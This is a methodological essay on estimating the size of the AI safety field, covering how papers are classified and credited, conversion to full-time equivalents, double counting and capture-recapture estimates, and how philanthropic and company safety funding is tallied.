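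The 4,000-paper database suggests how many papers appear elsewhere. Its author began with about 350 safety papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. The Tracker has 2,319 papers from the same period. Even if the database included all of them, it would have about 1,700 more, which either appeared elsewhere or fit only a looser definition. The database also misses groups that cite none of the field's usual references.

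ETO searched far more widely and found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The Tracker has 215 for 2019 to 2023. ETO's count is about 200 times as large, but its safety share, about 2% of AI research, is only about twice the Tracker's 0.9% for those years. Shares are easier to compare across sources than totals, because a wider search also finds more papers on other AI topics.

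### How much agreement between classifiers proves

Silva's study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences found almost the same trend as the Tracker.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva: safety papers | Silva: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
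| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two studies have too much in common for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. The Tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva's papers. Both studies used models from the DeepSeek family, gave them only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into nearly identical classes. All 17 of the Tracker's safety subdomains also appear among Silva's 19. The agreement shows that the procedure gives repeatable results, but not that the results are right. If DeepSeek's models tend to mistake some kind of product research for alignment, both studies will contain the same error.

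Silva's rerun with Gemma, a model from another family, is more informative. Gemma would have selected 12.5% of a representative sample as safety or ethics papers, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%. Both models had the same instructions, so this tests the choice of model and not the definition. A human then judged the 30 papers on which the two models disagreed at this stage and agreed with Gemma on 18, all of which DeepSeek should have dropped.

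Silva expected such errors and told the first model to keep doubtful cases for a stricter second step. That step cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so a modest change in strictness can remove almost a third of the count.

Two classifications can also produce similar totals from different papers. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences with keywords and then a language model. Papers that matched only their safety keywords make up 2.8% of the total, close to the 3.1% that Silva found over the same six years. But the two safety classes overlap so little that they consist mostly of different papers. Anyone using one classification to check another should compare them paper by paper.

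### Who gets credit for a paper

Google DeepMind researchers led 42 of the safety papers in the Tracker, which puts the company third, behind the MATS fellowship with 48 and the Montreal institute Mila with 46. Counting every paper with at least one author from the company raises its total to 107 and puts it first, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

The Tracker's rules favour fellowships in the first ranking. MATS counts as a paper's host even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements, while a company counts only if it led the work. The creators also say they were more lenient with Mila than with the companies. The gap between 48 and 42 is too small to show who does more research.

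The figure of 107 papers for Google DeepMind comes from whole counting, which gives every organisation full credit for each paper its staff helped to write. This is a reasonable way to measure how many papers the company took part in, but the organisations' totals can't be added together to get the number of papers, because a paper with authors at three organisations is counted three times.

Fractional counting avoids this. Strauss, Moure and colleagues used it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) to compare five AI companies with six American universities. If two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half a paper and half the paper's citations. The method reduced their sample by about two-fifths because co-authors at other institutions received part of the credit.

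Suppose, using invented percentages, that Google DeepMind supplied 60% of the authors on the 42 papers it led and 20% on the other 65. Its fractional count would be 42 × 0.6 + 65 × 0.2, or about 38, which is close to the 42 papers it led and far below the total of 107.

Fractional counting still doesn't measure effort, because it gives every author of a paper the same credit. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) lists a paper on filters against jailbreaks with 43 authors and another on responding quickly to new jailbreaks with five. Each author gets a credit of 0.02 for the first paper and 0.2 for the second. An engineer who spent a year building the filters would get about a ninth of the credit of someone who spent two weeks on the second paper. The first paper's title also mentions "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, and 2,000 hours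 is more than one FTE.

### What companies choose to publish

Papers seem to provide a public record of who worked on what at AI companies, which staff lists can't. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at the company. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, 24% studied models' internal mechanisms, and none dealt with controlling untrustworthy AI.

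Even the published papers were hard to collect. The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* omitted some relevant papers because of a programming error. A reader on LessWrong also reported that some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers were missing. The first-author rule leaves out more, because company researchers often help with papers that a student or fellow leads.

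The larger problem is that companies don't publish all their work. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A safety method may also make models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments. Details of a defence can help attackers get around it. And some researchers don't want to write a paper. Because interpretability is fairly harmless to publish and some work on resisting attacks is not, the published record will make companies look more interested in interpretability, and less interested in defences, than they are.

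*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure what share of the same three companies' publications was about safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. The share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. This surprised the author, who had expected Anthropic to do best.

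The result may be a poor measure of either company's research. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which the study hadn't searched. The author suggested another explanation, that the people who build Anthropic's products had become more vocal. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share even if its language-model research is as focused on safety as its competitors'.

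Secrecy about capability research distorts such shares too. Imagine a company with ten safety researchers and 90 capability researchers, each of whom finishes one project a year. It publishes five safety projects and five capability projects, so half its papers are about safety, although only a tenth of its researchers work on it. The next year, with the same people in the same jobs, it withholds four of its five safety papers because it decides they would help attackers, and safety's share of its papers falls to one in six.

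Real figures are consistent with companies publishing their safety work more readily than their capability work. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the five companies' papers on generative AI, after adjusting for authorship. Olson's column put safety staff at 3.4% of employees at four companies, two of which were not in the study. Much of the gap must come from the study's broader definition and from the many employees who do no research, but this publication bias would also produce a gap.

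Publication habits also change over time. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If so, a count of its papers could fall while its safety team grew.

### From papers to full-time equivalents

The simplest way to estimate the number of people from papers is to count authors. Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers on safety and ethics have 20,690 different authors, of whom 13,426 wrote at least one paper that matched their safety keywords. That is 22 times the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. But the author count covers almost six years and includes people regardless of how much time they spent on the research. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, 87% had just one paper in the data. Some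 were probably students who moved on or colleagues who ran a single experiment, while others may do safety research all year and publish it elsewhere.

To estimate FTEs, a statistician would need two more quantities:

FTE = papers per year × person-years of work per paper ÷ share of all safety research effort that leads to a counted paper

A field that publishes 100 counted papers a year, with half of its effort leading to those papers, has 100 FTEs if each paper takes half a person-year and 400 if each takes two. For AI safety, nobody has measured the effort per paper or the share of effort that leads to counted papers.

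The Shallow Review lists both papers and estimated FTEs for most research agendas, so it gives a rough idea of how much the ratio between them could vary.

| Agenda | Papers listed | Estimated FTEs | FTEs per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal signals into concepts) | 44 | 50–100 | 1.1–2.3 |
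| Reverse engineering of models | 33 | 100–200 | 3–6 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 | 10–20 |
| Safeguards | 6 | 100+ | 17+ |

One row has three FTEs for six papers, and another has more than 100 FTEs for the same number. For the Tracker's 999 papers from 2026, the lowest ratio of FTEs per paper would give about 500 FTEs, and the ratio for safeguards would give about 17,000. The FTEs are guesses, so these ratios are not measurements. The lists of papers are also selective. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety included about 700 of more than 2,000 collected links, according to its *Methodology*. Still, a mathematician working alone plausibly needs less labour per paper than a company team that builds and tests a product's defences.

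Even a well-measured average of person-years per paper would give the wrong count, because the mix of papers changes. Suppose university papers take half a person-year each and company papers take four. A year with 90 university papers and ten company papers represents 85 person-years, or 0.85 per paper. If the companies then stop publishing but keep their staff, and universities still write 90 papers, the old ratio gives about 77 person-years. The true figure is still 85, of which universities account for only 45.

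A usable conversion would need separate ratios for companies, universities and nonprofits, and for theoretical and experimental work. To get them, a statistician could draw a random sample of papers from each group and ask every author how many hours they spent on the paper and in which year, since a paper from 2026 may report work done in 2025. The statistician would also have to ask how much safety research they did that led to no paper. Researchers who published nothing would have to be surveyed too, and the statistician would need to find their names somewhere other than a list of papers.

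## Double counting and missed people

Finding safety researchers who publish nothing takes several sources, such as staff pages, fellowship alumni lists and university directories. Each new source adds some people and repeats others. Statisticians have to remove the repeats to avoid counting people twice, but the number of repeats also helps them estimate how many people are missing from every source.

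### Organisations listed twice

The first version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had two rows for Apart Research, which runs hackathons (short research contests) on AI safety. One row gave it 10 FTEs and the other 40. A reader asked whether the rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers, but McAleese, who wrote the analysis, was fairly sure they were a mistake. The corrected table has one row with 30 FTEs, which matches neither original figure, so McAleese must also have made a new estimate.

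An organisation can also legitimately appear on both the technical and the non-technical list. Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has 5 FTEs on the technical list and 20 on the non-technical list. That split is correct if about 25 people there do relevant work, but if 20 is the whole staff, McAleese has counted five of them twice. The rows don't show which is true.

Four other active organisations are on both lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety. In the worst case, everyone counted in the smaller of each organisation's two figures is also counted in the larger. McAleese would then have counted 5 + 10 + 10 + 25 + 5 = 55 FTEs twice, or 5% of the total.

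The American farm census has the same problem on a much larger scale. According to the National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Census of Agriculture Methodology*, the mailing list for 2022 had nearly 2.9 million records. The agency compiled it from sources such as lists of seed growers, pesticide applicators and veterinarians, so the same farm could appear several times under slightly different names. Software compared each new name with the existing list, discarded close matches and added names with no match. Staff reviewed the doubtful cases.

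If the software misses a match, a farm stays on the list twice, and if it makes a false match, it removes a real farm from the list. As a further check, the agency told farmers who received two forms to fill in one and send both back. Someone counting AI safety organisations could similarly send each one all the rows that might refer to it.

### People with two employers

The US government publishes two monthly employment figures, one a count of people and the other a count of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains that the household survey counts a person with two jobs once. The payroll survey collects its data from employers, so it counts that person once for each job. It also counts someone twice if they change jobs and are on both payrolls in the same pay period.

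An organisation-based count, like the payroll survey, can count someone twice if they work at two organisations. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, looked up the five people the Leverhulme Centre listed on the relevant page. One of them had already been counted at another Cambridge institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

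The OECD expects some people to be counted more than once when statisticians add up headcounts from several institutions, and suggests treating the total as a number of jobs. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) avoid this double counting if each institution reports only its own share of a person's time, because two half-time posts add up to one FTE. But McAleese estimated FTEs partly from team pages, which rarely show how much time each person spends on the team, so a researcher listed on two pages can easily be counted as two FTEs.

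### Why BLS could not add its green jobs

When BLS planned its two green-jobs surveys, it warned that they "may identify and count some jobs twice". For example, both surveys could count an engineer who cuts waste at a solar panel factory. Adding the 3.1 million output jobs to the 854,700 process jobs gives almost 4 million, but nobody knows how many of those jobs were counted twice.

One commenter on the draft definition asked how large the overlap would be. In the Federal Register's *Summary of Comments* (2010), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) agreed that this was of interest but said its data would give only an indication. After both surveys, BLS still described the extent of the overlap as unknown.

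One reason is that the revenue formula calculates a share of the workforce without identifying individual workers. At the window factory with 80 employees, it counts 20 jobs as green. If the process survey finds five people at the same factory who spend most of their time reducing waste, nobody can tell whether those five are among the 20.

Few workplaces were in both surveys. One sampled about 120,000 workplaces and the other 35,000, out of 6.7 million. If BLS had drawn both samples at random, with every workplace equally likely to be chosen, about 630 would have received both questionnaires. The real number was probably higher, because the process survey favoured large employers, but still small.

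One survey covered 2010 and the other August 2011. If they had covered the same date, the number of jobs that were green under at least one definition would have been between 3.1 million, if every process job was also an output job, and 3.95 million, if none was. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics told users not to add the two surveys' counts or treat them as the ends of a range, because the count of process jobs (854,700) is not a low estimate of the number of output jobs. It advised users to choose the approach that suited their question.

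Combining McAleese's list with the Shallow Review's estimates by research agenda also counts some people twice. If all 85 of McAleese's technical FTEs at the three largest AI companies work on iterative alignment, adding the Shallow Review's 500 for that agenda to McAleese's 1,100 overstates the total by 85. The overlap is probably much greater for interpretability, because many of the people working on it are at organisations on McAleese's list, such as Anthropic and Goodfire.

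### Fellows, contractors and their hosts

Two institutions may also count the same person for the same work. Employment agencies sometimes lease researchers to companies that do R&D, and the OECD tells the agencies not to report these people as R&D staff because the companies already do. In the farm census, officials on some American Indian reservations sent in one report for all the farming there. Some farmers had also replied individually, so the National Agricultural Statistics Service had to remove the duplicates.

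AI safety fellowships make this kind of double counting likely. A doctoral student might spend the summer at MATS on a project with a mentor at Google DeepMind. The university still lists the person as a student, MATS lists them as a fellow, and Google DeepMind may list them as an outside collaborator. All three could report the same three months of work, much as two foundations can report the same money when one passes on the other's grant.

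MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety together have 48 FTEs on McAleese's list. If all of that work also appeared under other organisations on the list, McAleese would have counted 48 FTEs twice. The number counted twice is probably much lower, because some of these people are organisers and many fellows come from places that McAleese doesn't list.

Under the OECD's rules, outside researchers count at the institution that runs the project and manages their work. If Google DeepMind runs the student's summer project, it should report the three months. If the student works on an independent project under the fellowship's supervision, MATS should report them. The university should report only the rest of the year. A safety survey needs to state this rule on the questionnaire, because each institution could reasonably count the student.

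### Removing the repeats

When two lists contain people's names, the number of different people on them is

people on at least one list = *n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. Lists of 400 and 300 people that share 150 names contain 550 people.

Finding *m* requires a way to tell when two entries refer to the same person. Names often aren't enough, because two researchers may both be called Wei Zhang and one researcher may publish under two surnames. Many academics have an ORCID, a free identification number for researchers, which would solve most of the problem in universities. Policy staff and company engineers often don't have one, so a survey would have to match them by name, employer and email address. For organisations, a company registration number or web address would have revealed that Apart Research was listed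 twice.

Statisticians also need identifiers to enforce the limit of one FTE per person. Suppose a university reports 0.7 FTE of safety research for a professor and an AI company reports 0.5 for the same person. Each figure looks reasonable, but they add up to 1.2, so the statistician should reduce the total to 1. The OECD gives the example of academics who consult for companies, and notes that statisticians can make this correction only if they know about both posts.

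Some organisations will refuse to give names, but they could instead say how many of the people they report also work for, or are visiting from, another organisation in the survey. If every organisation answers and nobody belongs to more than two, these answers count each shared person twice, so the statistician can subtract half the total of these answers from the headcount.

### Estimating who is on neither list

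Overlap between lists is useful as well as inconvenient. Suppose *N* people work on AI safety, and being on the first list makes nobody more or less likely to be on the second. The second list should then include the same share of the people on the first list as of the whole field:

*m* ÷ *n*₁ = *n*₂ ÷ *N*

Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

In the example, 150 of the 400 people on the first list, or 37.5%, are also on the second. If the 300 people on the second list are also 37.5% of the whole field, the field has 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800 people. The two lists contain 550 of them, so 250 are on neither.

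This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. With lists of this size, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 70 people, which is small compared with the errors from how people make the lists.

Governments use the same method to check their censuses. The U.S. Census Bureau has used it, under the name dual-system estimation, to check every American population census since 1980 (*Post-Enumeration Surveys*). For the 2020 census, the Bureau interviewed a separate sample of people, asked where they had lived on 1 April 2020, and looked for each of them in the census records (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021).

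The farm census builds its second list from sampled areas of land. Interviewers covered about 14,000 of these areas and recorded the farms they found, whether or not they were on the mailing list. The agency then sent census forms to about 41,000 operations that seemed to be missing from the mailing list, and confirmed that 1,913 of them were farms. Because each sampled area represents many others, those 1,913 farms represent a much larger number of missing farms, most of them small.

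The farm census doesn't apply one formula to the whole country. It estimates each farm's chance of being caught, meaning that the farm is on the mailing list, replies, and gets the right classification. Small farms have a lower chance than large ones. The agency also allows for respondents that are not really farms, and gives each one the weight

weight = chance that it really is a farm ÷ chance that the census caught it

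If a census response is 90% likely to come from a real farm, and the census has a 60% chance of catching a farm of that type, the response counts as 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 farms. In a safety survey, a doctoral student in a little-known group might have only a one in four chance of being on the list and replying. If the student certainly does safety research, the reply would count as four people.

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the number of AI safety researchers. McAleese's tables can't support one because they mostly give FTEs for whole organisations, not the names of staff. Someone could use the method to estimate the number of organisations instead, by comparing the tables with an independently compiled directory.

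### Lists from the same network

The main difficulty with capture–recapture is that the lists must be independent. The head of MATS shared data with McAleese, so a second list based on MATS alumni would include many of the same people. The large overlap would make both lists look nearly complete, even if both missed most researchers outside the MATS network.

The table splits the two lists from the example into people with links to known safety organisations and people without them.

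| Group | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With links | 350 | 252 | 147 | 600 |
| Without links | 50 | 48 | 3 | 800 |
| Everyone, calculated together | 400 | 300 | 150 | 800 |

Estimating the groups separately gives 600 + 800 = 1,400 people, whereas the single calculation gives 800. From the same lists, the estimated number of people on neither rises from 250 to 850. The single calculation assumes that everyone is equally easy to find, but here the people with links are about seven to nine times as likely as the others to be on each list.

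Splitting the field into groups therefore helps, but the estimate of 800 for the second group depends on only three people who appear on both lists. With four shared names it would have been 600, and with two it would have been 1,200. A survey would need much longer lists of people outside the known organisations to get a usable figure. Splitting also cannot reveal people who had no chance of being on either list, such as an engineer at a company that publishes neither papers nor staff pages.

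Lists can also overlap too little. A reader of McAleese's post found three policy groups missing from it. If those three are treated as a second list, the two lists share no names, so *m* is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of organisations. The overlap is zero because the reader was correcting the first list rather than compiling a separate one.

The lists must also use the same definition. Suppose 100 of the 300 people on the second list work on bias, which the first list excludes, so none of them is among the 150 shared names. Counting only the other 200 gives 400 × 200 ÷ 150, or about 533 people instead of 800. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If someone comparing the lists fails to recognise 15 of the 150 shared names, it rises from 800 to 889. If one list is a year older than the other, everyone who joined the field in between looks like someone the older list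 missed.

The best second list for AI safety would be independent of the field's own networks, just as the farm interviewers' list is independent of the mailing list. A statistician could test how well existing lists cover universities by choosing 100 computer science departments at random and asking everyone in them about their research. This wouldn't work for AI companies, because there are only a few large ones and outsiders can't interview a random sample of their staff without permission.

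### Which error is larger

Double counting can outweigh missed people even in an official census. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Results for Puerto Rico*, the 2020 census overcounted the island's population by about 174,000, or 5.7%. It wrongly included an estimated 319,000 records, 294,000 of them duplicates. Because the net overcount was smaller than that, the census must also have missed about 145,000 people or more.

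In McAleese's count, double counting is probably a smaller error than missing people. The worst cases for organisations on both lists and for the three hosts come to 55 + 48 = 103 FTEs, or about 9% of the total. Even if people with two affiliations elsewhere added another 5% of the total, the repeats would be about 160 FTEs. The true figure is probably well below that, since it would only be that high if Epoch AI, OpenAI and the others had no separate technical and policy staff.

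McAleese's count could easily have missed more than 160 FTEs. Olson's figure for the three largest AI companies is higher than McAleese's, and if just half of the difference consists of real safety researchers, McAleese missed about 140 there. The count also leaves out many Chinese groups and most part-time safety researchers, and people with no visible link to known safety groups wrote 84% of the 2026 conference papers on safety.

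One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated how many people its count misses. McAleese's 2022 post listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 post lists more than 100 for the same year. The reader inferred that McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count. For the technical list, that would mean another 300 to 600 FTEs.

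McAleese agreed that the new post includes more organisations, but it also uses a different method. In the old post, McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new post uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded. This change alone raises the figure for 2016, so the revision is weak evidence about how many people are missing from the count now.

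It is less clear whether the non-technical list overcounts or undercounts. It may miss many policy researchers, but it also includes people whose work has little to do with AI safety, such as most of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre. Matching names would remove duplicates but not these people. The two errors can offset each other, so a list of 500 that misses 150 people and wrongly includes 150 others would still have the correct total.

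Even if these errors cancelled out and the total were correct, it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know what the field consists of. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that a census whose errors cancel out overall but differ greatly between groups can be less fair than one that misses 1 to 2% of everybody. If McAleese's list has too many people at British policy centres and too few at Chinese universities, a funder could conclude that China needs more safety researchers when the main problem is that the list missed many of those already there.

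Double counting will matter more as people add sources to find those McAleese missed. University directories would turn up new researchers, but also many already listed through a fellowship or a nonprofit. Fellowship records are especially likely to contain duplicates. If programmes report 2,000 graduates in a year and 400 people each completed two programmes, only 1,600 different people graduated.

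## Measuring money and computing power

Money, like people, can be double counted, because every organisation that handles a grant may report it. Statisticians avoid this by counting what each organisation spends on its own research rather than what it gives to others.

### What performers spend

In R&D surveys, each organisation reports what it spent during the year on research that it carried out itself. Adding up these amounts for companies, government bodies, universities and nonprofits gives a country's total. Under the OECD's rules, each organisation's amount has three parts:

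R&D spending = labour + other current costs + capital purchases

Labour costs cover pay, pension contributions and payroll taxes, but only for the time people spend on R&D. They also include stock options, which could matter a lot at AI companies. If a company's valuation doubles and it grants its alignment researchers the same number of options as before, its measured safety spending may rise even if the researchers do no more work. Other current costs include rent, electricity and payments to outside researchers who work on the organisation's own projects. Capital purchases are things the organisation will use for more than a year, such as buildings and machines.

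Survey respondents then report where the money came from. Sales, loans and investors' money are internal funds, and research grants are external. Interpretability research that Anthropic pays for with investors' money therefore belongs in the total, although no list of grants would include it.

An unrestricted donation counts as internal funding, even if the recipient spends it all on research. Profit that an evaluation group makes on routine tests and spends on developing better ones also counts as internal. A nonprofit funded by general donations could therefore appear to finance itself, so a safety survey should ask about such donations separately.

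The OECD prefers figures from the organizations that carry out R&D to figures from their funders, because a foundation that made a three-year grant in December cannot yet know how much of it will be spent on R&D, or in which year.

### Why funders report different totals

According to OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), figures from the government budgets that fund R&D come out sooner than survey results, and statisticians can sort them by objective. Sorting by objective is important for AI safety, which is more an objective than a field of research. If a budget item covers both R&D and other work, statisticians estimate the R&D share with a coefficient. They exclude money from outside the government budget. If an institute's budget is 10 million and 3 million of that comes from clients who commission research, the government's contribution is 7 million.

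The two kinds of figure can move in opposite directions. In March 2026 the OECD reported that R&D spending in its member countries had grown by 2.6% after inflation in 2024, while government R&D budgets had fallen by 4.1%. This is possible because companies carried out 73% of the R&D and much of their money never passes through a government budget.

The totals also differ when agencies and performers report the same government money. For 2015, the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) gives $128.6 billion of federal R&D support as reported by American agencies and $113.1 billion as reported by performers. Companies reported receiving $19.5 billion, while agencies reported giving them $47.5 billion. All other performers together reported about $12 billion more than the agencies did, which reduces the $28 billion gap for companies to an overall gap of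 $15.5 billion.

*Research and Development Funding* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that an earlier gap, of about $5 billion in 1998, arose mainly because agencies reported what they had committed and performers reported what they had spent. Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same calendar. When a company sells research, the buyer reports the price, which includes profit, while the company reports only its costs. A defence ministry may count an entire aircraft contract as R&D when the manufacturer counts only part of it. If a foundation pays a fellow directly, the university where the fellow works may have no record of the money.

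Since nobody can remove all these differences, the OECD recommends publishing them with their causes where known. An AI safety survey could do the same by asking both funders and recipients about the largest grants.

### One grant, three announcements

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a regrantor, an organisation that passes on other people's money. The regrantor keeps $1 million for administration and gives $9 million to a safety lab, which pays a university $2 million to do part of the research.

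| Organisation | Receives | Passes on | Keeps for administration | Spends on its own R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | – | $10m | – | – |
| Regrantor | $10m | $9m | $1m | – |
| Lab | $9m | $2m | – | $7m |
| University | $2m | – | – | $2m |
| Total | $21m | $21m | $1m | $9m |

If each grant gets a press release, the announced sums add up to $21 million. The R&D performed is $9 million, because distributing research money is not R&D. Counting the regrantor's administration as support work raises the $9 million to $10 million, the amount the foundation originally gave.

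Performers can still get the sum wrong. If the lab reports all $9 million as its own research and the university also reports its $2 million, the total is $11 million. If the lab leaves out the university's part and the university doesn't report it either, because it thinks it sold a service, the total is $7 million. Who should report the $2 million depends on the work the university does. If the university runs its own research project, it should report the $2 million. If it only labels data for the lab's experiment, the lab should report the full $9 million.

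The totals in the US survey of university research count money twice when one university passes it to another. According to NCSES, the US agency for science statistics, universities reported passing $5.2 billion of research money to other universities in fiscal year 2023 and receiving $5.3 billion from them. NCSES corrects for the double counting when it compiles national figures. The two amounts cover the same transfers but differ by about $100 million.

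The timing also differs. If the lab and the university spend their money evenly over three years, they perform $3 million of R&D a year, even if all three announcements came out in the same week.

### What philanthropists give

The best recent list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grantmaking platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers 13 funders, and adding up its rows gives about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 figure, or 72%.

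Both totals include some money twice, as Manifund warns. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and each has its own row. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors, so the money it "directs" belongs to other people, who may be listed elsewhere. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $45 million in its first round. Part of that comes from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Lightcone adds a 5% fee for itself and its evaluators, half of what the regrantor in the example keeps.

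Even a single funder's total depends on whether it counts money allocated, granted or spent. The $1 billion listed for Coefficient in 2026 is its allocation for catastrophic risks, a broader category than AI safety. The two relevant funds in its public database showed only $287 million for the year so far. The database leaves out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million. The Redwood grant covers two years, so much of it may pay for research in 2027 or later.

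Some of the estimates are rough. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at $354 million by doubling the rise in a counter on its website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November figure is $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed.

A grant announcement isn't final either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its main recommendations for 2026 on 30 September, withdrew one of them three days later, and by mid-October had lowered the total by about $1.4 million, to $63.13 million.

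Some of this money also pays for work other than R&D. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes support work such as courses, events and career advice. Separating support work from research would require a description of every grant. If a nonprofit does both and receives a general grant, statisticians would also have to ask it how it split the money.

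Funders' lists can also put research money under the wrong cause. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work affects. If one of these companies spends the investment on AI safety research, a list of grants could record the money as malaria funding. The company's own accounts would show the research as paid for with internal funds.

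### The $25 billion pledge

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion. That is 44 times the 2025 total on Manifund's list, so the pledge would make up nearly all of any AI safety funding figure that included it.

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $25bn | All the pledge's causes, including curing diseases |
| Planned giving in 2026 | $1bn | All causes |
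| Expected AI safety grants in 2026 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Grants the foundation was finalising in June 2026 | Over $130m | "AI resilience" |
| Grants on a published list by 1 November 2026 | None | "AI resilience" |
| R&D performed with the money | Unknown | – |

The expected $250 million is 1% of the pledge. The July bulletin treated the $130 million as grants already made, but according to the November bulletin, the foundation was still finalising those grants in June.

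The foundation's priorities extend well beyond AI safety. According to Manifund, it now has programmes for life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy, and is developing another on AI's economic effects. AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. If the foundation divided the $130 million equally among these four areas, model safety would get $32.5 million.

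The equal split is invented, and some of the other work could also qualify. Research on stopping models from helping terrorists belongs in the core of the field. A faster way to make vaccines would limit the damage from a natural virus as well as one designed with AI, and a health foundation might fund research on it even if AI did not exist. The main objective of that research is therefore probably not AI safety.

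A statistician should record the $25 billion once, as a pledge, and leave it out of every annual total. The money should enter the funder figures when the foundation makes a grant and the R&D total when a performer spends it. Otherwise the same dollars could count as a pledge in one year, a grant in the next and research in the year after that.

Some estimates start even further from any research. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) starts from another estimate, of $370 billion in philanthropic assets that could support $37–100 billion of spending a year on all causes. It then estimates how much could reach AI safety, given how easily donors can sell their assets, how fast they give and which causes they choose. The result is useful for a nonprofit planning its next decade, but it measures only what donors could give.

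### Governments and companies

Government spending on AI safety is harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, and nobody has published their individual contributions. Under the rule for government budgets, only the British government's share would count as government funding. The Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences are also backers, so their contributions may already be in Manifund's total.

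The table shows what each of these figures measures.

| Source | Year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders on Manifund's list | 2025 | About $566m | Mostly granted or directed, with some repeats |
| The same list | 2026 | About $1.85bn | Expected |
| UK Alignment Project | Not an annual figure | Over £27m | Pooled government, company and philanthropic money |
| AI companies' own safety research | – | No published total found | – |

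None of them shows what performers spent, and companies' spending, which is missing, may be one of the largest amounts. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's column each cost their employers between $500,000 and $1.5 million, pay alone would be between $190 million and $560 million a year. These costs per person are invented, but not extreme for leading AI companies, and they exclude computing power. The companies could therefore be spending as much on safety as all the philanthropists on Manifund's list combined.

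### Estimating a safety share from national accounts

Economists have had to estimate investment in AI as a whole without good company data. OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains a method that the OECD and the European Commission published in September 2025. It starts with official totals for broad categories of investment, such as R&D, software and computer equipment. It then multiplies each total by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of AI's share:

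AI investment = sum of (total investment in a category × AI share of that category)

For R&D, the coefficient is the average of AI's share of a country's patents and AI's share of its scientific publications. For computer hardware, it is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information technology. The method gives €257 billion of AI investment in the European Union in 2023, of which 73% was private.

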